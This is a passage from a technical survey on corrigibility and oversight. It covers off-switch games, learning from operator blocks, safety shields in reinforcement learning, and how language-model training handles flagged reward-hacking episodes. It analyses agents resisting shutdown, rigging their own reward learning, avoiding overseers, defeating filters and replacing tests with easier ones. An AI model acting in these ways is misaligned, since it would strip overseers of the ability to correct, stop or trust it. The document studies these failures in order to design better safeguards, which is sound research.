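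One reply is that the agent does not need to look after the button. Indifference is enough if the gate runs on a separate system that people maintain and the agent cannot reach. This is reasonable for a tool-using agent whose calls pass through somebody else's server, but less so when the agent administers the server.

A developer could also reward the agent for reporting faults in the gate. Soares and colleagues distrust such additions because they think a penalty for tampering leaves the agent's motive in place, so the agent looks for forms of tampering that the penalty does not cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Their criticism is strongest when the agent gains from avoiding interruptions. When interruptions are inert, the agent gains nothing by avoiding them, and even a small reward could be enough to make it report a fault.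 The reward would need careful design, because rewarding an agent for every fault it reports also gives it a reason to cause faults.

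## The off-switch game: a block as evidence about what people want

Designers can rarely be as sure of a robot's reward function as Orseau and Armstrong assumed. If the function leaves out something people care about, an operator's block may be the first sign of the omission, and a robot that doesn't learn from the block will propose the same mistake again. This evidence argument for learning from refusals is the main theoretical case against inertness.

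*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the argument its standard model. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is U. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, bypassing the person, which yields U; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait for the person to permit it or press the off switch. The robot's goal is to maximise value for the person, so the two agree on what counts as a good result.

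### Why an uncertain robot waits for the verdict

For example, an office assistant program proposes to cancel a recurring order because its user no longer seems to want the goods. Cancelling has a value of 1 if she doesn't want them and -3 if she does. The assistant estimates a 0.2 probability that she still wants them.

If the assistant doesn't ask, it can get at most max(E[U], 0), the better of acting and switching off. Here E[U] is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so it would cancel.

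If it asks, a rational user permits the action when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. The result is U in the first case and 0 in the second, which is max(U, 0), so asking is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same holds for the averages, so

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

In the example, asking is worth 0.8, which is 0.6 more than acting at once. This gain equals the expected loss that the user's block prevents, a loss of 3 with probability 0.2. The gain disappears only when the robot is certain whether the action is good or bad.

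Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The value of waiting depends on the link between the block and U. If the off switch were equally likely to be triggered for good and bad actions, as it would be by a lightning strike, waiting would be worth some fraction of E[U] and could never beat the better of the other two options. The learners in the previous section treated their operators roughly this way, as interference unrelated to the task.

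### When the person makes mistakes

Let π(U) be the probability that the person permits an action of value U. Waiting is then worth E[π(U)U], and its advantage over acting at once is

E[−U(1 − π(U))].

The advantage of waiting over acting is the average harm that blocks prevent, minus the good they prevent. Waiting is therefore better than acting only if blocked actions are bad on average, so an agent with a reason to accept blocks also has a reason to treat them as evidence.

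Suppose the user is busy, and blocks 90% of bad cancellations but also 20% of good ones. Asking is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.58, compared with 0.2 for acting at once. But if the loss from a bad cancellation were only 0.5, acting at once would be worth 0.7 and asking 0.63, so the assistant would do better to act without asking her. With her error rates, the two options are worth the same when the loss is about 0.89.

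Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a general formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where π′ is the rate at which the chance of permission rises with U, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty and a discerning person raise the first term. The second is the price of being overruled at random. Their example of a negative Δ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, since the car knows what to do and the toddler would press a big red button for no good reason. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

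A designer could strengthen the robot's reason to wait by making it more uncertain than it should be, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this also makes the robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* lists three assumptions that the result needs: a rational person, a game that the two play only once, and no penalty for asking. In the example, asking is worth 0.38 more than acting, so an assistant that subtracted 0.4 for interrupting its user would cancel without asking.

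### How much one block teaches

The game gives the robot a reason to obey a block, but it ends with the person's decision, so the robot never makes a later choice that the block could inform. The evidence argument adds that later choice. If the same order comes up again next month, the assistant can use the first block as evidence about what the person wants, and Bayes' rule determines how much the block should change its estimate.

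With the busy user, the probability that the action is bad and she blocks it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The probability that it is good and she blocks it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After a block, the probability that the action is bad is therefore

0.18 / (0.18 + 0.16) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53.

The assistant's estimate has risen from 0.2 to 0.53, and the expected value of cancelling has fallen from 0.2 to about −1.1, so it should stop proposing the cancellation unless it learns something new. But 47% of this user's blocks are false blocks, so a system that stored each one as "never cancel this" would be wrong almost half the time.

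If she blocks only 2% of good cancellations, the second product falls to 0.016 and the probability rises to 0.18 / 0.196 ≈ 0.92. Blocking 100% of bad actions instead of 90% would help far less. With a false-block rate of 20%, it would raise the probability only from 0.53 to 0.56.

The lesson also depends on how common bad actions are, as these figures for an overseer who catches 90% of them show.

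| Share of proposals that are bad | False-block rate | Probability of "bad" after a block |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.53 |
| 20% | 2% | 0.92 |
| 1% | 20% | 0.04 |
| 1% | 2% | 0.31 |

A competent agent makes few bad proposals, so most of its blocks may be false even when the overseer is good. Outages also weaken the evidence. If a gate with the careful overseer fails closed and is down for a tenth of all proposals, it blocks 91% of bad actions and 11.8% of good ones, and the probability that a blocked action is bad falls from 0.92 to 0.66. If the refusal record separated outages from judgements, the probability for a block based on judgement would return to 0.92. Repeated blocks add less evidence than they seem to. If two independent reviewers with the busy user's error rates both blocked an action, the probability that it is bad would rise from 0.2 to 0.84, but a program that applies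 the same rule to the same proposal twice supplies only one piece of evidence.

The penalty of −1 in the earlier three-action example did not depend on who issued the block. A learner trained on it learns what the overseer tends to stop, which only partly reflects what the user wants.

### What a block is evidence of

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat switching a robot off as one of many kinds of behaviour that reveal what a person wants. People also demonstrate a task, compare two attempts, push a robot's arm aside or give instructions. In each case, Jeon and colleagues ask which options the person was choosing from and what each option would have made the robot do. Someone who presses the off switch could have done nothing. Pressing it means that the robot stays where it is for the rest of the episode, and doing nothing means that it completes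 its planned path. If r is the reward function, the probability of a press is

P(off | r) = exp(β r(stop)) / [exp(β r(stop)) + exp(β r(continue))],

where a larger β describes a more reliable person. The robot multiplies this by its prior probability for each candidate r and rescales, as in the calculation above.

Under the formula, error rates depend on the stakes. With β = 1, the assistant's user would block 95% of cancellations with a value of −3 and 27% of those with a value of 1. After a block, the probability that the action is bad would be 0.47, slightly lower than with the busy user, even though the user in this case misses fewer bad actions.

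On this reading, a block shows only that the person judged stopping better than continuing. It does not show which part of the plan was wrong or what the person would have preferred. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a related limit. When a person's action is optimal under two possible goals, the robot can remain uncertain about which is the true one, even if the person never errs. The user might block the cancellation because she wants the goods, or because she wants to wait until a refund arrives. If she would certainly block in both cases, her block does not change the odds between them, but a one-line reason from her would show which is true.

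A person's choice of feedback can also carry information. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it, which suggests that no small correction would have been enough. That inference fails if the person had only a stop button. Jeon and colleagues also warn that a robot with the wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand.

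How much a block reveals about what a person wants also depends on what the person could see. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who wants some files deleted. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Her assistant has code that is equally likely to work only on 1.0 or only on 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. Running old code on the old system is worth 3, and running new code on the new system is worth 5. Old code on the new system fails harmlessly, for a payoff of −1, while new code on the old system crashes the computer, for a payoff of −5.

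If the assistant always asks, the pair can average at most 1. If it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, they average 1.75. So even with a perfectly rational user and shared goals, the assistant sometimes acts without asking her under the best policy. When she blocks the new code, she reveals which version she has. She still wanted the files gone, so an assistant that took the block as a sign that she wanted to keep them would have learned something false.

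Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always defer without loss when the person knows everything the assistant knows. They also show, counterintuitively, that giving the person more information can sometimes make an optimal assistant defer less.

### A robot that misreads the order to stop

The calculations so far assume that the agent's model of the person is roughly right. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asks what happens when it is not. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot tries to maximise a reward function that only the person knows.)

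In Carey's game, a hidden parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows it. A safe action is worth 1, and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In one case out of ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot computes the value of the risky action as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The faulty robot then prefers the risky action whatever θ is, and takes it even when the person orders it to shut down. Shutting down is never the best choice under its own reward function, so it can explain the order only as a random human error, which it expects less than 1% of the time.

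The error and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of games, and the person loses 50 points each time. That subtracts 2.5 from her average, more than the 2 points she could ever gain, so she would do better not to use the robot. Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the shutdown order. The person now tells it to take the safe action and shuts it down if it disobeys, which earns her 1 point in 90% of games and 0 in the other 10%, an average of 0.9.

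Even this protection fails if the robot can find a route on which nobody can press the button. Carey therefore argues for a small, verified shutdown module that works despite large errors elsewhere, and an agent with no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies a similar idea inside the agent by giving deference its own utility function and ranking it above the task reward, so that deference no longer depends on uncertainty about what people want.

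Carey's objection is decisive against a design in which the agent's inference determines whether a block takes effect, but it is weaker against learning from blocks in general. If a separate gate enforces the block, a robot that misreads it wastes a proposal and may learn the wrong lesson, but the dangerous action still does not happen.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

In the off-switch game, a robot has a reason to wait only while the person knows something it does not, and that reason weakens each time the robot learns from a block. The office assistant defers to its busy user when it puts the chance of a bad cancellation at 20%. Suppose it studies her habits and its estimate for some class of orders falls to 5%. Acting at once is now worth 0.80 and asking 0.745, because her mistaken blocks lose more value than her correct ones save. Below about 7%, the assistant gains by acting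 without asking her.

That is harmless if the 5% is accurate. The LessWrong article *updated deference* considers an agent whose way of learning about human values leads it to the wrong conclusions. Such an agent might welcome shutdown while it is ignorant, but it would do better by its own estimate to avoid shutdown, observe people until it can learn no more, and then act on the result. From then on, it averages over any remaining uncertainty and behaves like an agent with a fixed goal. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

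*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem using an AI system that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. When people rush to switch it off, the system treats this as evidence about colour, asks which colour they prefer, and carries on with red. The article also records an exchange between Stuart Russell, who co-wrote "The Off-Switch Game", and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI. Russell objected that the example works only if the system starts out assigning zero probability to every goal without paperclips. He argued that an agent with a broad prior would keep asking permission, and that one whose final estimate was off by 0.1% would still serve people better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops deferring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain,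 and that every learning rule anyone can currently state would converge far from human values.

They disagree about whether an agent's model of what people want can be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent may not value learning at all, and that one that does may not be certain it will learn people's actual preferences. Nobody has shown that a real system can have a prior broad enough for evidence to correct errors in the agent's model, so it would be imprudent to let an agent skip the gate based on its own confidence.

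### Agents that choose their evidence

An agent that learns from verdicts can also influence which verdicts it gets. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their reward function while already acting to maximise it. Its running example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. Being a banker earns a reward of 10, and being a doctor earns a reward of 1.

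A learning process is *unriggable* if the reward function that the agent can expect to end up with, averaged over what might happen, is the same whatever policy it follows. It is *uninfluenceable* if the agent learns about its reward function only by learning facts about the environment that its actions cannot change. Formally, some fixed rule P(R | μ) must assign probabilities to reward functions R in each environment μ, so that after any history h

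P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h),

with the sum running over environments. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse does not always hold.

If the parents are sure to agree, asking either one reveals a settled fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its goal by choosing whom to ask, and the process is riggable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of banking is the same whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree the goal depends on whom the child asks. Armstrong and colleagues show how much this can matter with a chess player whose goal, to win or to lose, depends on a coin toss that it can choose to invert. The odds of each goal stay at one half, yet the player will invert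 the toss so that its goal is always to lose, which is easier.

They also trained agents on a small grid version of the career example. When both parents would say "doctor", the agent learned not to ask. Because it hadn't asked, its goal remained an even mixture of the two careers, so it pursued the banker's money and scored 4.9 by its own measure. By the doctor's standard it earned −0.1, when it could have earned 0.9. An agent that expects a refusal has the same reason to avoid the overseer.

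Whether learning from blocks is riggable depends on the learning rule. Suppose the office assistant treats every blocked action as forbidden and every approved one as allowed. The busy user blocks 34% of its proposals and a more careful colleague blocks 19.6%, so the assistant can end up with fewer forbidden actions by sending its requests to the colleague. A Bayesian assistant that knows both people's error rates can't expect to make its beliefs more favorable this way, because it treats each verdict only as evidence about what the user already wanted. With the busy user, it expects a block 34% of the time, which would raise its probability that the action is bad to 0.53, and an approval 66% of the time, which would lower it to 0.03. These average to 0.2, the probability it started with. The average is also 0.2 with the colleague.

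This protection lasts only while the learning rule uses the correct error rates. Suppose the assistant words its requests so vaguely that the user catches only half of the bad ones, but the learning rule is still set to a 90% catch rate. The assistant's average estimate of the probability that a request is bad then falls from 0.20 to 0.16, even though its requests are no better.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest defining the reward counterfactually, so that the agent can't gain by influencing it. If an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. It gains nothing by doing so if its goal is instead to maximise what the person would have written had nobody turned the agent on. For a gate, the nearest equivalent is the verdict an overseer would give on a description the agent did not write. Armstrong and colleagues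 also concede that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. Most systems that learn from refusals as they go meet that condition.

### Lessons that leave the gate in place

None of these objections rules out letting a refusal change which actions an agent proposes, as long as nothing the agent learns changes whether its proposals go through the gate. The assistant that has reached 5% would then lose 0.055 per proposal by asking a user who often errs. Its owner can accept that loss, because the 5% comes from the model that the gate exists to check.

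What the system learns from a block should also reflect how reliable blocks are, which people can measure without modelling the overseer. If reviewers examine a random sample of blocked actions and find that 53% were bad, the system should learn that a similar blocked proposal has a 53% chance of being bad. Training on each block as if it were certainly correct doesn't meet this standard, and neither does any rule that counts outages as judgements.

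Finally, the agent should have as little control as possible over the evidence. Armstrong and colleagues note that developers usually learn a reward function first and optimise for it afterwards, and the manipulation they describe arises when one agent does both at once. A developer can keep the acting agent's policy fixed, let people select and review its blocks, and use the results to train the next version. An agent that cared about its successor's goals could still try to influence them through the actions it proposes, so reviewers should add their own test cases.

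## Shielded learners: what to record when an unsafe action is replaced

Some gates check actions against a mathematical model of the system, which makes them more reliable than a busy person. A learner that trains behind such a gate may never have an accident, and so may never learn what causes one. The dependence argument against keeping blocks inert is that if refusals don't change the learner, the system is safe only while the gate is running.

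Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call such a gate a *shield* in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. They compute it before training from a coarse model of the environment and a safety rule written in a formal language for statements about time. They treat the rule and model as a game between the system and the environment. An action is safe if the system can still avoid breaking the rule afterwards, even when the environment makes the worst moves the model permits.

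One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres flow in per second while the valve is open, the outflow may be zero, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. The learner's task is to find out which water levels use the least energy, which nobody knows in advance.

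### Before the learner or after it

A *preemptive* shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. The learner then never proposes anything unsafe, so there are no blocked decisions to record. A *post-posed* shield checks the action the learner has chosen and replaces it if it is unsafe. A post-posed shield also works on a finished policy that has no information about the shield.

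Let φ(s, a) be 1 if the shield accepts action a in situation s, and 0 if it does not. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write the policy behind a preemptive shield as

π_m(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) / Σ φ(s, b) π(b | s),

with the sum running over all actions b. This is the rescaling that gave B and C probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in the three-action example. If the shield instead replaces unsafe actions with a draw from a fixed distribution π_r over the safe ones, the effective policy is

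π_eff(a | s) = φ(s, a) π(a | s) + u(s) π_r(a | s),

where u(s) is the probability that the learner proposes something unsafe. An even draw between B and C would give them 0.55 and 0.45, and a shield that always falls back on C would give them 0.3 and 0.7. To leave more of the choice to the learner, Alshiekh and colleagues let it submit a ranked list, from which the shield executes the first safe action.

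They also show that standard learning algorithms keep their convergence guarantees when used with a shield, because the shield and the environment together form an ordinary Markov decision process. This holds only if the rule for choosing replacement actions stays the same over time, and the learner may need to observe the shield's internal state.

### Two answers for the replaced action

When a post-posed shield replaces an action, the learner updates its estimate for the executed action as usual. It is less clear what the learner should record for the action it proposed. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss giving that action either a penalty or the reward that followed the replacement.

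Suppose the tank holds 95 litres and the learner proposes to open the valve. The shield keeps it closed, which earns a reward of 5. The table shows the estimates a simple value-table learner would eventually reach under each answer, and also if it recorded nothing for the proposed action.

| Record for "open" | Value of opening | Value of staying closed | Choice without the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
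| Penalty of −1 | −1 | 5 | stay closed |
| Reward that followed | 5 | 5 | either |
| Nothing, initial value 0 | 0 | 5 | stay closed |
| Nothing, initial value 10 | 10 | 5 | open |

If "open" is recorded with the reward that followed, the learner has no reason to prefer staying closed. Its value of 5 for opening is accurate as long as the shield replaces "open" with "stay closed", but without the shield the same choice could flood the room. Alshiekh and colleagues accept that an optimal policy may then include unsafe proposals, so this way of recording requires keeping the shield permanently.

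They say that the shield has to stay on even with penalties, because the final policy may still contain unsafe actions. A learner receives penalties only for unsafe actions it has proposed, and it may not have proposed all of them.

Recording nothing comes closest to an inert block. The learner's value for opening the valve then stays at its initial setting, however often the shield intervenes. Programmers sometimes set initial values high to encourage exploration, and with such a setting this learner would propose opening the valve every time the level reached 95. In a neural network, the value would instead depend on what the network had learned in other situations. In either case, the learner's behaviour without the shield would be largely accidental.

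Penalties hurt performance in one of their experiments, in which a robot had to visit two regions of a 15×9 grid without hitting the walls or a moving opponent. Only the shielded learner that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. Those that received penalties, or proposed one action at a time, settled on worse paths. On a smaller grid, a shielded learner with penalties reached the maximum reward, while an unshielded one with large penalties did not. In a driving task, a shielded learner without penalties never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. All of these results come from learners with their shields on, so they don't test the dependence argument.

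### Four kinds of training record

Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways of recording an unsafe proposal:

| Their name | Action recorded | Reward recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | reward of the executed action |
| Adaption penalty | proposed | the same, with a penalty added |
| Safe action | executed | reward of the executed action |
| Both | one record for each action | penalty for the proposed action only |

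Researchers have not settled on one way to record a replaced action. Of the 21 general-purpose methods in the survey's overview, nine use the naive record, six add a penalty, and two record the executed action. The other four use a special algorithm, apply the shield only after training, or have no entry.

The survey's experiments use two balancing tasks, an inverted pendulum and a quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane. Krasowski and colleagues trained five algorithm variants with ten random seeds each. Every shielded learner stayed safe throughout. Penalties gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions on the quadrotor, averaged over the five variants.

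The table below covers three of the variants on the quadrotor, with a shield that replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Each cell gives the mean reward after training, where closer to zero is better, and the share of steps on which the shield changed the action.

| Record | PPO, continuous actions | PPO, discrete actions | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | −0.43, 86% | −0.42, 82% | −0.18, 7% |
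| Naive | −0.39, 23% | −0.13, 2% | −0.19, 12% |
| Adaption penalty | −0.28, 10% | −0.11, 0% | −0.21, 13% |
| Both | −0.36, 41% | −0.38, 32% | −0.21, 6% |

The choice of which action to record made little difference for TD3, an off-policy method, but it mattered a great deal for PPO, which is on-policy, because the shield had chosen many of the executed actions. PPO learners trained on executed actions still proposed unsafe actions on more than 80% of steps. Recording the executed action was right for the interrupted Q-learning robot, but it would be a poor default for PPO.

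The intervention rate is a rough measure of dependence, since removing the shield has less effect on a learner that it rarely corrects. But Krasowski and colleagues measured the rate with the shield on. The shield keeps the drone in states from which it can recover, so a low rate is weak evidence of what the policy would do after its first uncorrected mistake. When trained without a shield, discrete PPO ended with a reward of −0.11 and no safety violations, as good as the best shielded version, while continuous PPO had a violation rate of 0.94.

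Shields of this kind may also reject safe actions, by design, because the safety check must never accept an unsafe one. A penalty therefore teaches the learner to avoid some harmless actions. Penalties still gave the best average results on the quadrotor, but Krasowski and colleagues warn that other tasks may need careful tuning and that a learner may find ways to exploit the penalty.

### The snake experiment

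In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tested the dependence argument by training learners behind a shield and then removing it. They used a two-player version of the game Snake, in which each snake moves through corridors and tries to eat all the apples of its own colour before the other snake finishes. At every crossing, the shield calculates how likely each corridor is to lead to a collision within a fixed number of steps, and blocks those that are too risky.

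Könighofer and colleagues trained deep Q-learning agents for 270,000 steps in four settings: one with no shield, one with a strict shield that gave no feedback, and two with what they call *informed* shields, which gave the learner a reward of −100 for each blocked action. One informed shield was strict and blocked corridors with a collision risk above 1%, while the other was permissive and used a threshold of 50%. The learner received the −100 for every blocked corridor at a crossing, including those the snake would not have chosen, so it got more information than it would have from refusals of its own proposals.

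During training, all the shielded learners earned more reward than the unshielded one. But every 10,000 steps, the experimenters also ran the current policies for 1,000 games without a shield, and the unshielded learner did best in those games. The pattern was clear for a cautious agent that earned no reward for cutting off its opponent. It failed to learn the safety constraints when trained behind a shield without feedback, and did no better with the permissive informed shield. The strict informed shield reduced its collisions considerably, but it still had more than the agent trained without a shield.

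A second agent had rewards that encouraged it to take risks and cut off the other snake. These are its final results over 1,000 games, with the average reward in brackets.

| Training | Wins without a shield | Wins with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 (78.13) | 913 (95.97) |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 (39.06) | 906 (93.26) |
| Strict shield, −100 per blocked action | 776 (60.28) | 919 (97.50) |
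| Permissive shield, −100 per blocked action | 741 (45.05) | 925 (96.89) |

With the shield on, the four policies perform almost equally well. Without it, the learner that had no feedback wins 172 fewer games than the one that trained unshielded. Penalties from the strict shield close 45% of the gap in wins and 54% of the gap in reward.

Könighofer and colleagues suggest that penalties don't close the whole gap because they fall on actions that could lead to a collision later, whereas an unshielded learner loses points for the collision itself. The shield may also have kept the learners out of dangerous positions, leaving them little practice at escaping.

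The gap matters more the more often the shield is missing. If a fraction q of games takes place without it, the learner with strict penalties wins 919 − 143q games in a thousand, and the learner that trained unshielded wins 913 − 43q. The second wins more only when q is above 6%. The six-game difference at q = 0 could easily be due to chance, so the true threshold might be quite different. The learner without feedback wins 906 − 208q, fewer than either of the others at any q.

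The dependence argument is therefore right about inert blocks in this experiment, but learners that learned from blocks still depended on the shield. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on during use, however the learner was trained. Even the learner that did best without a shield failed to win 130 games in a thousand, whereas no policy lost a game through a collision with the strict shield on. Penalties are worth using because they make a shield failure less damaging, but they don't justify switching the shield off.

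### A blocker trained on a person's refusals

Shields like these need a model of the danger. When nobody can write one, a person can decide which actions to block. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders and colleagues used a person's blocks to train both the agent and a blocker, a program that takes over the blocking from the person. One block therefore changed the system by two of the routes described earlier, the gate's rules and the agent's weights.

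This means oversight takes less human time, but it also passes the person's mistakes on to both the blocker and the agent. If she wrongly blocks a kind of action, the blocker will tend to keep blocking it and the agent will tend to stop proposing it, so people have fewer chances to notice the error. Someone would have to let a few of the blocked actions go ahead in a harmless setting to learn whether blocking them was a mistake.

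Actions that the blocker wrongly lets through are harder to detect because they leave no refusal record. Langlois and Everitt cite an agent from this work that learned to defeat its filter. Reviewers of such a system would therefore also need to examine a sample of approved actions. The convergence argument for fixed shields does not apply while the blocker is still learning, because the agent's environment changes whenever the blocker does.

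### A mask written into the prompt

Language models can receive a mask as text. In *VAM* (verbalized action masking), Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to play chess from prompts that list the moves it may choose. If the model writes a move that is not on the list, a checking program gives it a fixed penalty and ends the attempt. Unlike a preemptive shield, this kind of mask produces refusals that the model can learn from.

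The program removes moves to encourage exploration, not to ensure safety. The model answers the same prompt several times. If none of the answers is the move a chess engine rates best, the program removes the valid moves the model has already tried and prompts it again with the shorter list. A good legal move can therefore be allowed in one round and penalized in the next.

The penalties in the corridor taught an agent not to descend staircases, but here the model can see the list, so it can learn to follow the list instead of avoiding a good move everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found that their method improved on strong baselines in both puzzle solving and full games. That result concerns chess skill and doesn't show how the model would behave without the list. A model that has learned to rely on the list may depend on whoever writes it, as a shielded learner depends on its shield.

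The penalty can also affect moves that were on the list. Zhang and colleagues use GRPO, a training method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation.

Refusing one move can change what the model learns about other moves that the checker accepted. Suppose three allowed moves earn rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Their scores are 1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, so training discourages the two weaker moves. If the group also contains a forbidden move with a reward of −1, the allowed moves' scores become 0.78, 0.47 and 0.47, and training now encourages the two weaker moves.

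### Corrections that the robot never carried out

Inert blocks can also prevent a robot from finishing its task. *Learning from Runtime Feedback Through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. In one simulation, a robot had to pick up an onion without disturbing the bottles around it. A runtime shield called AEGIS kept steering the gripper away from the bottles, and therefore away from the onion. The policy kept trying the same approach, the shield corrected it continuously from step 40 to step 88, and the robot ran out of time at step 309.

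Their remedy, FailBank, turns the shield into a teacher that only observes. The policy acts without correction in a simulator, while the teacher, which knows the objects' exact positions, logs a would-be block at each step, meaning the correction it would have made. Everything that happens in an episode results from the policy's own actions, which avoids the problem of crediting a replaced action.

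After each episode, FailBank discards invalid corrections and gives each of the rest a weight of 0, 0.25, 0.6 or 1, based on what happened after the correction. Progress on the task and safe recovery raise the weight, while contact with other objects and repeated corrections lower it. FailBank also keeps successful actions that needed no correction, so that training preserves what already works. It adds the accepted records to a growing bank and uses them to train a small set of extra parameters on top of the original model. The new version replaces the old one only if its error on held-out data and its departure from the original model's actions stay within fixed limits.

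This resembles the position that a refusal should have lasting effects only after review, except that a scoring rule replaces the reviewer. Unlike a reviewer who reads only refusal records, the rule can use what happened after the uncorrected action. However, it cannot establish what the correction would have achieved, because the robot never carried it out.

Cui and colleagues collected data on one task and tested on ten, using two models, π0.5 and π0. The cost in the table measures contact caused by the policy, so lower is better.

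| Method | π0.5: success | π0.5: cost | π0: success | π0: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 66.0% | 47.76 | 47.5% | 10.62 |
| AEGIS shield | 49.1% | 29.01 | 44.9% | 6.27 |
| FailBank, no shield | 74.5% | 30.76 | 54.4% | 8.09 |

On average, a policy that had learned from would-be blocks was more successful than a shielded policy and caused only somewhat more contact. This is stronger evidence against inertness than the snake experiment, because here the learner improved on the shielded system even after the shield was removed.

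Many individual results were weaker than the averages. FailBank improved both success and contact cost in only 8 of the 20 combinations of task and model, though AEGIS did so in only 3. About two thirds of the original contact cost remained for π0.5 and three quarters for π0, and with π0 it was 29% higher than under AEGIS. The method also has narrow requirements. Of the 29 models Cui and colleagues considered, only these two had suitable published weights, the right kind of action output and enough room for improvement.

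AEGIS is also at a disadvantage in this comparison because it has to estimate object positions from images, while FailBank's teacher receives them from the simulator. Some of FailBank's advantage may therefore come from better information during training. A shield with equally good information might have interfered less, though it would still have had to keep the gripper away from bottles next to the onion.

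FailBank's policy and the unshielded snake both learned from mistakes they were allowed to make in a simulation. Developers can't allow this when mistakes are irreversible and no good simulator exists. They can still penalize blocked actions, but in the snake game penalties closed only about half the gap. They would therefore also have to keep the shield running and plan for its failure.

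## Flagged episodes in language-model training: discard or penalise

The shields and correction systems above check whether an action is dangerous. Developers who train language models have a different problem, because a model's worst episodes can be among its best-scoring ones. For example, a model rewarded whenever its program passes a set of tests may learn to replace the tests with easier ones. Scoring well without doing the task is called *reward hacking*.

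By the time anyone notices a hack, the episode is over and there is no action left to block, but the developer can still block the hack's effect on the model. A *monitor* reads finished episodes and flags suspected hacks. The developer can then drop the flagged episodes from the training data (screening) or give them a negative reward (a penalty). Penalties for shielded actions made the snakes less dependent on their shield, but without those penalties the snakes would have learned nothing from the block. In language-model training, a hacked episode that the developer neither drops nor penalises counts as a success, so training makes the hack more likely.

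### Four answers to one prompt

GRPO, the training method used for the chess model, has a simpler version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. An answer's score, called its *advantage*, is then its reward minus the group's mean reward.

Suppose a model answers a programming problem four times. One answer is a hack and one is an honest solution, and both score 1. The other two are wrong and score 0. The mean score is 0.5, so with no intervention the hack and the honest solution each get an advantage of +0.5.

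If the developer screens out the hack, the other three answers have a mean reward of 1/3. The solution's advantage rises to +0.67, and the hack gets no update. If the developer instead sets the hack's reward to −1, the mean is 0, so the hack gets an advantage of −1 and the solution gets +1.

To see how these numbers affect a policy, suppose the model can only hack, solve or fail, with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%, and has a separate logit for each. Training applies one policy-gradient step of size 1, summing the updates from all remaining answers.

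| Treatment of the hack | Advantage: hack | Advantage: solution | Advantage: each wrong answer | New chance of hacking | New chance of solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 41% | 41% |
| Screening | no update | +0.67 | −0.33 | 25% | 49% |
| Penalty | −1 | +1 | 0 | 7% | 53% |

Screening keeps training from reinforcing the hack but does not train the model against it. The advantages of the three remaining answers add up to zero, so the hack's logit does not change. Its probability rises very slightly, to 25.2%, because failing loses a little more probability than solving gains. The policy still changes, since the solution gains more than it would have if the hack had stayed in the group.

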